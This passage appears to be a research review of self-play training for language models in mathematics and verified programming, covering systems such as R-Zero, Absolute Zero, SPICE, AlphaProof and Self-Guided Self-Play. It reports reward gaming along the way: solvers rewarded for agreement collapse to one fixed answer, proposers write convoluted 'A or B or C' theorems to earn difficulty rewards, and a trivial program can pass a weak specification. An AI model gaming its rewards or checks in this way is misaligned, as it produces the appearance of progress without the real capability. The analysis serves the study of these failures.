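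If the errors have nothing in common (ρₑ = 0), they cancel out, however many labels are wrong. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from voting were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct adjustments. In a batch where 76 questions had a wrong majority, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. In a separate test, flipping up to 30% of true marks at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones ruined it.

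Deng and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their voting-based training method, a single attempt becomes about as reliable as the model's original majority vote. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that the model could not produce before. Wilson and colleagues found somewhat larger gains in practice. On test problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, training produced a correct majority about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would. But the main effect was still to make single attempts more reliable, and training with true answers gave better final results.

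Their training problems came from an existing collection, though, and a proposer might choose problems differently. A proposer is rewarded most for questions that split the solver's answers, so it could end up writing similar questions that all lead the solver to the same mistake, and the errors would then no longer cancel out.

### Running code

Running code gives the answer without a vote. Absolute Zero uses this for three types of task. For example, a program might double a number and add one. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input 3 and must predict the output, 7. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 7 and must find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it sees a description and pairs such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5, and must write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

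None of this is mathematics of the kind that appears in the tests, but mathematics scores rose anyway. Zhao and colleagues report these averages over six mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

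All three task types seem to matter. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on deduction alone, it averaged only 32.0 in mathematics. While solving abduction tasks, the model often tried an input, traced the program, and tried again when the output didn't match. This kind of trial and error is also useful in mathematics, which may be why the skill transferred.

Zhao and colleagues compare their gains with those of six models that other teams had trained on programming problems from existing collections, which gained 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That average overstates the contrast, because four of the six started from the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had already trained to answer questions and which scored 37.0 before the other teams trained it further. The two that started from the Coder version gained about four points, well short of Zhao and colleagues' 15.2.

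Absolute Zero's self-play brought the ordinary 7B model to 38.4, only 1.4 points above the Instruct model's 37.0. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained the same base model on 8,500 human mathematics problems, reached 38.5. Matching that result without using any human problems is a real achievement, but it shows only that self-play can replace a few thousand ordinary exercises, not that it can go beyond human material.

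Running code works for fewer kinds of problems than voting does. A run shows what a program does with one input, whereas a theorem usually covers infinitely many cases. Code can check a numerical answer or find a counterexample, but it usually can't confirm a general proof.

### Answers from documents

SPICE, a system from Meta, takes its answers from text that people have written. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with an answer from that passage. The solver is the same model but sees only the question. Liu and colleagues trained the model for 640 steps, using 20,000 documents about mathematics and general reasoning.

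One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. By step 480, it was asking about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to use proportions to work out the distance to the star, though the answer was still the Earth–Sun distance given in the passage.

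Liu and colleagues compared all three substitutes by running R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves. These are the averages over the seven mathematics tests, again calculated from the individual scores:

| Source of answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 48.6 |
| Voting (R-Zero) | 45.0 | 52.3 |
| Running code (Absolute Zero) | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| Documents (SPICE) | 50.6 | 54.3 |

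SPICE did best on both models, though its lead over the method that runs code shrank from 4.2 points on the smaller model to 1.7 on the larger. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SPICE's score matches the best competing score to the decimal on four of the seven mathematics tests. On OctoThinker-8B, the same happens on seven of the eleven tests in the full comparison. These matches are odd, and the table comes from the SPICE paper itself, so an independent rerun is desirable.

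Liu and colleagues also trained the four-billion-parameter model without documents. Its average over all eleven tests rose from 35.8 to 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents in the same experiment. So the documents account for about three of the eight points gained, and self-play without them accounts for the other five. A second system, PasoDoble, supports the idea that outside text helps. Its proposer and solver draw on a knowledge base of pretraining material, and according to *SPADE* (2026), it kept improving past the point where R-Zero levelled off.

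Documents give more reliable answers than a vote if the proposer reads them correctly, but they bring back the dependence on people that self-play was meant to remove. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of SPICE and concludes that fully self-driven improvement remains an open problem.

### What "zero data" leaves out

R-Zero and Absolute Zero both have "zero data" in their titles, which means that self-play used no outside problems or answers. Before the first round, the models had learned from enormous amounts of human text, including mathematics, whereas AlphaZero started from random play.

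The gains varied with the starting model. Absolute Zero's method added 10.9 points to Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 to Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost no success on the tests before this training. R-Zero added only 2.7 and 2.1 points to the two OctoThinker models. The starting model would probably matter less if self-play were supplying most of the mathematics. Some of the test problems may also have been in the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues list memorisation and contamination of this kind among the known risks when models train on their own labels.

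Self-play can still be useful to a pretrained model, just as a student who has read many textbooks can still learn from exercises. A loop that starts from human knowledge might eventually go beyond it. The comparison with AlphaZero isn't evidence that it will, because these experiments don't show a model building up mathematics from nothing.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) started both of its models from random parameters. The proposer wrote short programs in a minimal programming language, and the solver learned to predict their output one byte at a time. The proposer received a higher reward for outputs that would push the solver further in the direction it had recently been learning. Neither model trained on human text, although the researchers used some natural data to choose settings such as the learning rate.

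The solver's predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily with more training. Within 512 rounds, the proposer also produced programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and the powers of three. Random sampling produced neither in 164 million programs. The solver could also add two numbers when given several examples.

This is the closest parallel to AlphaZero among these systems, and it suggests that a loop can create useful structure without human data. But it is still very far from mathematics, because the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and predicting bytes is a different task from solving problems. Cowsik and colleagues present the random start as a controlled experiment and don't think practical systems need to copy it.

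### Small models and easy tests

None of the four main systems used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. GLM-5, a general-purpose model of 2026, has 744 billion, about 50 to 250 times as many as the models in these experiments. The tests consist largely of school word problems, competition questions for teenagers and university exercises, while the leading systems of 2026 prove new theorems. The hardest tests also have few questions. Each year's AIME has 30, so when Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from 6.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 papers, the model went from two correct answers to four.

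Newer work has improved the methods more than the scale. The largest models in the rerun by Deng and colleagues have eight billion parameters. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the same limit, and trains a model to turn practical planning problems into equations for optimization software. That model outperformed GLM-5 at this, so a small model can gain a lot from self-play in a narrow field with a dependable checker.

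Zhao and colleagues find it encouraging that larger models gained more. In mathematics, the three Coder models gained 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, from the smallest to the largest. But the 14-billion-parameter model started below the 7-billion one, at 20.2 against 23.9, and a larger model from the same family is unlikely to know less mathematics. Its low starting score probably reflects trouble with the test format, which would inflate its gain. The final scores of 26.5, 39.1 and 43.0 are less encouraging, since doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters added about four points. Three sizes are also too few to predict what the same training would do for a model fifty times larger.

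## What changes when a proof checker marks the work?

By one estimate, about half of R-Zero's labels were wrong by the third round. A proof checker removes this problem. When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, so a solver can't earn rewards by agreeing with itself. The proposer can write any statement the formal language can express.

A rejected proof is less informative than an accepted one, because the statement may still be true. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is useful. It accepts a proof of "if P, then P" just as it accepts one of a deep result, so a proposer could fill a training run with correct but worthless exercises. Dong and Ma call the proposer's reward the major technical challenge in their system, even though Lean checks every proof.

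### Starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called Minimo that learns without any human theorems or proofs. It starts with the axioms of one area, such as arithmetic or group theory, and a language model with random parameters. The model both writes conjectures and guides the search for proofs.

An untrained model would normally write gibberish. Minimo prevents this by allowing only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. It then searches for a proof in Peano, a formal language with a finite list of moves at each step. When it finds one, it calculates how likely the model was to produce that proof. Minimo labels a conjecture "hard" if its proof is among the least likely tenth, "trivial" if it is among the most likely half, and "easy" otherwise. The model trains on the labelled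 conjectures, and in the next round Minimo prompts it for hard ones.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, so it had few proofs to learn from. Poesia and colleagues therefore also used the failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo keeps this as a new theorem and trains both roles on it. A single round of searches can supply hundreds of true statements. Without this step, the proposer increasingly proposed easy conjectures in all three areas the researchers tried.

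Training lasted five rounds, with 200 conjectures in each. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also got better at theorems that people had chosen, including 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the right variable.

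The harder conjectures were mostly just longer. In the last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. Multiplying by e changes nothing, so this amounts to little more than e = e. Poesia and colleagues trace the weakness to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo never reuses a theorem it has proved, so every proof has to start from the axioms and can be exponentially longer than one that uses lemmas.

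### Conjectures that are barely provable

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover starts much further along, with a model that can already write Lean proofs. It also has a target, LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements without proofs. The same model writes conjectures and tries to prove them. To teach it to write conjectures, Dong and Ma took pairs of theorems that came from the same library file and used the same lemma in their proofs. Given the lemma and the first theorem, the model learned to produce the second.

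Each round of self-play then has five steps.

1. **Seed theorem.** The system picks a statement that it has already proved, along with the proof and a lemma from it. It removes duplicates and some of the seeds whose lemma appears too often.
2. **New conjecture.** The proposer writes a related statement. From the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, it produced the conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.
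3. **Proof attempts.** The solver tries each conjecture 32 times, and does the same for each LeanWorkbook statement that it has not yet proved. The system limits the number of conjectures so that they take no more than half of the attempts.
4. **Selection.** The system keeps conjectures that the solver proved in between one and eight of the 32 attempts, with a proof that uses the seed's lemma. It then discards the fifth of them with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. Finally, it gives more weight to some conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved statements.
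5. **Retraining.** The proposer trains on the selected conjectures. The solver trains on recent correct proofs of statements that it proved less than half the time. Every so often, Dong and Ma go back to the original model and retrain it on all the correct proofs so far, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

Over 48 rounds in Lean, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and attempted 241 million proofs, generating 51.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total. By the end it had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook.

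The previous best was 13.2%, from expert iteration, which alternates between attempting a fixed set of problems and training on the correct proofs. Another group got that figure with a different model, so the proposer may not account for the whole difference. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration on their own model with the same number of attempts per round. Self-play did much better, but they report this comparison only in a graph.

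A separate experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, better isolates the proposer's effect. Dong and Ma took partly trained models from a self-play run and switched them to expert iteration. The run that continued with self-play proved more statements for the same number of attempts, probably because the conjectures gave the solver many more correct proofs to learn from.

The 28.5% is also better than it looks, because many LeanWorkbook statements are impossible to prove. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found 13 unprovable as written, for example because the original problem had left out an assumption. If those 20 are typical of the unproved statements, about 54% of the collection is provable, and the system had proved just over half of that. The sample is small, so the provable share could be anywhere from 39% to 69%.

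Self-play also helped on other problems. On miniF2F, the final model proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for a model trained from the same starting point with ordinary reinforcement learning. Including the conjectures in the final retraining added two or three points on tests of this kind, so the solver learned something from them that helped on other problems. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, the final model solved only 8 of 644.

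Some of the conjectures were still strange. One was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is 0 for any whole number x ≥ 2. Lean accepts the weaker statement because it is true, but a mathematician would have no reason to state it. Dong and Ma suggest that even this conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

Other provers soon scored higher. A November 2025 table by Hubert and colleagues lists miniF2F results of 80.7% for Kimina-Prover Preview, 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for AlphaProof, though AlphaProof used a corrected version of the test. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Kimina-Prover used large-scale reinforcement learning on a 72-billion-parameter model. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on synthetic problems and learned to correct its proofs using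 the checker's feedback.

General-purpose models can now also compete with specialised provers on the standard tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes several systems that do this by giving such a model access to Lean, with no further training. One of them simply connects Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a set of Lean tools. Self-play has improved too. In a later system by Bailey and colleagues, a model with seven billion parameters solved more of its target problems over a long training run than a model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each problem.

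### The same loop for computer programs

A proof checker can also mark programs. Wilf and colleagues applied self-play to Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program and any proof steps Verus needs to verify it. Verus then checks whether the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary software tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

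The guarantee covers only what the specification requires. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The equivalent in mathematics is misformalization, where the formal statement differs from what its author meant.

The proposer in this system adapts without training. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and its pass rate determines whether the problem is labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer is then given 12 labelled problems and prompted to write a new one at a chosen level. The solver trains only on programs that Verus accepts, because Verus sometimes fails to confirm a correct program, and learning from rejections would then penalise correct programs.

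Wilf and colleagues started with a three-billion-parameter model and Dafny2Verus, a collection of 274 problems. They tested the results on Dafny2Verus and on two collections not used in training, MBPP and HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the original problems only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
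| Full self-play | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Self-play with the same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

The new problems helped overall only when Verus checked the solutions. Without it, self-play did no better than training on the original problems. The comparison is harsh on unchecked self-play, because the solver trained on every program it wrote, right or wrong. A vote or a few tests would have removed some of the errors.

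The difficulty labels mattered much less. The solver's average pass rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on problems meant to be hard, and the two groups overlapped a lot. Varied examples helped more than labels on two of the three collections, mainly because the proposer repeated itself less. With varied examples, it produced about two and a half times as many distinct problems.

The abstract reports improvements of up to 9.6 times. That figure comes from a separate experiment in which self-play started from MBPP's own 78 problems and reached 36.8%, compared with 3.8% from training on those problems alone. Prompting did better than that training, at 6.5%, and self-play's improvement over prompting was 5.7 times.

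Increasing the number of new problems per round from 1,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score in this setting from 22.3% to 44.3%. Spreading the problems over several rounds also helped. On Dafny2Verus, 1,000 new problems in one round gave a score of 21.0%, while five rounds of 200 gave 42.3%. Part of that gain could come from extra practice, because the solver attempts the older problems again in every round. In a summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Wilf and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually teach itself in any field where a computer can check correctness mathematically.

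### AlphaProof and variants of one hard problem

AlphaProof combines a proof checker with the kind of search that AlphaZero used for board games. Its neural network takes the current state of a Lean proof (the known facts and the remaining goals), suggests tactics, and estimates how many more the proof will need. The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs.

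At each state s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

π(a|s) is the probability the network assigns to tactic a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that tactic there. The sum counts all the tries from that state. The factor c(s) controls how much the search explores, and τ adjusts how strongly the network's probabilities guide it. Q is γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish and γ is a number below 1, so Q is highest when few tactics are estimated to remain. The rest of the formula favours tactics that have a high probability under the network but that the search has rarely tried.

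Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. The search then tends to work on the part that looks hardest, because proving the easy parts is wasted effort if another part is impossible to prove.

The main training used the 80 million formal problems described earlier. A program called the matchmaker gave them to the solver, choosing at random whether to request a proof or a disproof. This made the checker more useful, because the solver could get a correct answer on a false statement by disproving it, instead of failing every time. The matchmaker favoured new problems and those with mixed results, and allowed more search time after failures. This stage took about 80,000 days of computing on a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips. Producing the formal problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

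When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof trains on variants of it. Google's Gemini model, prompted with examples of how to vary a problem, writes simpler versions, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Another program systematically changes the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants, such as those whose text is closest to the original, are used to generate more, over as many as 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and the original, and stops once it has proved the original.

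Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Method and computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

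The variants helped solve many more problems, but with 100 times as much computing (50 TPU-days instead of 12 TPU-hours). These figures don't show how many more problems search alone would have solved with the same increase.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of training on variants of the problem. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past IMO problems: it solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

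AlphaProof is only partly an example of proposer-solver self-play. In the main training, the matchmaker adjusts to the solver's results, but it only chooses among existing problems. Training on variants comes closer, because Gemini writes new problems for a solver to learn from. But the paper doesn't describe any training of Gemini on the solver's results, and which variants are developed further depends on features such as similar wording. The proposer that Wilf and colleagues used is also untrained, but it is given the solver's results and can adjust the next problems.

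### Formal self-play in 2026

*CompassPlay*, from September, is one of the newest systems that train a proposer with Lean. Over much of the run, the version that penalised copying had solved an average of 13.6 more of the 3,323 target theorems than the version with the ordinary difficulty reward. The version that mostly copied its starting theorems was also ahead of the ordinary version, by 3.1. These differences are tiny and come from single runs. If a proposer that mostly writes copies can do about as well as the others, the choice of conjectures may not have mattered much to the final totals in this experiment.

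Chen and Li approach the choice of conjectures mathematically. In the network of theorems described earlier, they count not only the theorems that a solver can prove but also those nearby:

K_τ = {all theorems within τ links of one that the solver can prove}.

Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems. The first solver's six are closely related, so they share most of their neighbours and K_τ is small. The second solver's six come from different areas, so K_τ is larger and the solver has more theorems to try next. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that picks new theorems to increase this variety, though a varied set of theorems can still be unimportant.

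Other recent work has borrowed from AlphaProof without adding a proposer of this kind. *NanoProof* (2026), an open prover released in October, mostly follows AlphaProof's search and also gives priority to theorems at the edge of the solver's ability. Its one addition is to give less attention to theorems it has already proved with a single tactic, because no shorter proof is possible.

Google DeepMind has moved toward general-purpose models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini writes a Lean proof, reads the checker's error messages and tries again. The full version can also ask AlphaProof to fill gaps, and its copies share a pool of partial proofs to build on. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars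 each. A basic version with only Gemini and Lean later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. The researchers tested the basic version only on problems the full version had already solved, so the comparison doesn't show that the two would do equally well on the whole list.

Nexus sets itself problems in one sense, because it breaks a theorem into lemmas. On one Erdős problem, AlphaProof failed to prove a lemma that Gemini wrote. Gemini split it into smaller ones, and after several more revisions AlphaProof proved them all. Writing lemmas this way resembles a proposer's work, but neither model trains on the results.

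The unsuccessful attempts also show why the checker is needed. Gemini often put the whole difficulty into a lemma that restated the theorem, even when instructed not to. It also relied on "known" results that don't exist. Lean leaves such gaps open until they are proved, so none of these attempts counted as a success.

Nexus also proved a conjecture generated in 1996 by Graffiti, a program that produces conjectures automatically. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe linking automatic conjecturing with automatic proof as a future opportunity. So as of May 2026, Nexus could solve open problems but did not yet include a proposer that learned from the solver's results.

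## Why do self-play loops stop improving, and what keeps them going?

Self-play loops tend to improve quickly, level off, and then get worse if they run long enough. Most published runs stop before the decline. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each, and all six followed this pattern. For R-Zero, they also tested the solver at several points in the run, giving it eight attempts at each of 500 problems.

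| Round | Correct on a single attempt (%) | Correct at least once in eight (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

By round 15, the model was much worse than it had been at round 2.

There are four common explanations for why self-play loops stop improving. Wrong marks may teach the solver mistakes. The problems or the solver's answers may lose variety, which leaves little new to learn. The proposer may write problems that are hard but artificial. Or training may only make the solver more reliable at what it could already do, in which case progress ends once it is reliable. Several of these can happen at once, and R-Zero probably suffered from at least the first two, since by one estimate half its labels were wrong by the third round.

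### Wrong marks

Researchers can respond to wrong marks by improving the reward or by keeping bad problems out of training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which matters more. Their four-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict what they print. A filter, called the gate, admitted a program only if it ran without error and printed the same output on two runs.

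They switched the gate on and off and varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended either on the program's real output or on agreement among the solver's answers. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver missed a target, which was either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. To rule out quirks of Python, they repeated the runs in a tiny language with 15 operations, where every program that runs returns exactly one whole number. The last two columns show the percentage of test outputs predicted correctly.

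| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
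| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

Every combination of rewards worked with the gate on, but with it off, every combination failed in Python, for two reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output had to learn from programs whose output depends on things like random ordering, so the correct answer was partly arbitrary. The tiny language has no such programs, and there the solvers that learned from real outputs stayed close to where they started.

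Surprisingly, when the solver's reward came from agreement and the gate was off, a proposer that used real outputs sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues think this is because this proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

They then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its real accuracy on the training problems was already growing, but its test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy then fell from 65.1% at a 20% leak to 0.4% at 40%. An average over a broader mix of tests still looked normal at 40%, so a team that watched only the average would have missed the collapse. The exact thresholds are doubtful, though, because a run that began with a strict gate and switched to a 5% leak after 150 steps ended at 48%, while the run that leaked 5% from the start ended at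 67%.

This remedy only works for problems that can be run as code. There is no comparable test for whether a mathematics question in ordinary language has one definite answer. Strict filtering also doesn't keep the loop improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were both valid and at a useful difficulty. The solver kept learning from stored problems for a while, then stopped.

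### Loss of variety

The solver's answers can become less varied even when all of them are graded correctly. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Researchers track this through entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero's training, and fell more slowly when they left the proposer untrained.

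In a self-play loop, this also harms the proposer. Bailey and colleagues tried training their Lean solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver soon gave almost the same answer on each attempt, so it solved a problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the loop did no better than training without a proposer. They instead chose to train only on correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of one half or less, which kept entropy stable.

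The problems also lose variety. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) scored R-Zero's questions by how many different word pairs they contained. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but mainly because the questions had become very long. The longer questions were also harder to answer, so the proposer was rewarded for them even though they didn't require deeper reasoning.

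The remedy, R-Few, adds a small amount of human material from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer gets zero to five human examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and generated questions that it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time. The table gives the average score over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3 model. General-Reasoner is another team's model, trained on the whole collection.

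| Method | Human items | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With about 2,300 human items, R-Few scores roughly 1.5 points higher than R-Zero, and with 11,600 it scores 2.5 to 3 points higher. The questions also kept their variety and stayed about the same length. The larger R-Few model's lead over General-Reasoner depends entirely on one competition test, AMC. Without AMC, General-Reasoner is ahead by 0.1 points. The solver trained for only 100 steps, which is too few to show whether a few thousand examples prevent a later decline or just delay it.

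Wang and colleagues offer a way to see the decline coming. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. If ℓ(D) is its average prediction error on a set of text D, the new information in round t is

C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1}),

where the small model has trained only on D_{t−1}. When C_t is near zero, the new round looks just like the old one. In the R-Zero run it reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping once C_t had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds raised the average accuracy of the six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%. This avoids the decline but doesn't raise the peak. In a separate run of their own method, adding outside problems that resembled the solver's mistakes raised the mathematics average by another 2.1 points.

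### Hard but artificial problems

Lean prevents proofs from being marked incorrectly, but Bailey and colleagues found that Lean-based self-play still levels off. They attribute this to the proposer's reward, which over a long run teaches the proposer to write theorems that are difficult only because they are convoluted. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role to prevent this.

All three roles start from the same seven-billion-parameter prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The solver tries to prove 3,323 target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate level. For each target that it has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem. The Guide then scores the new theorem for quality. The proposer's reward multiplies two parts:

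reward = (1 − p) × G

Here p is the solver's pass rate on the new theorem. The first part is set to zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. G is the Guide's score:

G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and is highest for a lemma that would make the target much easier to prove. A renamed copy of the target gets 0. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and measures how tangled the conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need. A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets G = 0 whatever its other scores are.

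Suppose the solver proves a new lemma in two of eight attempts, so 1 − p is 0.75. If the lemma has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no needless assumptions, then G is 7 and the reward is 5.25. If the proposer makes the same lemma harder by adding several unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, the reward is zero.

The researchers compared the full system with a version that had no Guide. After about four million attempted proofs, its proposer began to write far more theorems of the form "A or B or C". These theorems eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. This proposer supplied more theorems of usable difficulty than the full system did, but the solver proved fewer targets. For one target about side lengths, the full system's proposer wrote a version that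 assumed an ordering of the sides, a case that a proof of the target has to deal with. The proposer without a Guide wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

Linking new theorems to unsolved targets seems to matter more than the Guide. When the researchers removed both, the proposer still wrote many difficult theorems, but the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. An untrained proposer that saw the targets did somewhat better, until the solver had mastered the kind of theorem the proposer wrote.

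The Guide still relies on people. The researchers wrote its rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to mark them down. The Guide also doesn't learn during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that it would need to learn for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping-stone problems change as the solver improves.

The main run lasted more than 230 rounds and produced more than six billion tokens. To compare methods over the long term, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once:

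R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far and R₀ is the share proved at the start. C_mid marks the halfway point, and B controls how fast the curve approaches its ceiling, A. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% for the full system and 65.5% without the Guide. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is only a little larger than the uncertainty. The full system was also ahead throughout training, which is stronger evidence that the Guide helps.

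The best method without a proposer had a ceiling about seven points lower. It never proved 1,346 of the targets, and self-play proved about 130 of these, or nearly 10%. Self-play had about twice as many attempts, but it made progress on these theorems from the start. It also overtook Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover after about one million attempts.

The small model took 6.3 million attempts to overtake the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. It had eight attempts at each theorem per round for about 200 rounds, and a theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem and no training on them. The result shows that long practice on a set of problems can make up for a great difference in size on that set, but not that the small model is the better prover on new theorems.

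### Does training add ability or only sharpen it?

A solver might improve on every test without becoming able to solve anything new. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts before training and 25 times in 50 afterwards. It has become much more useful, but it could already find the solution before training. Researchers call this "sharpening" and test for it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

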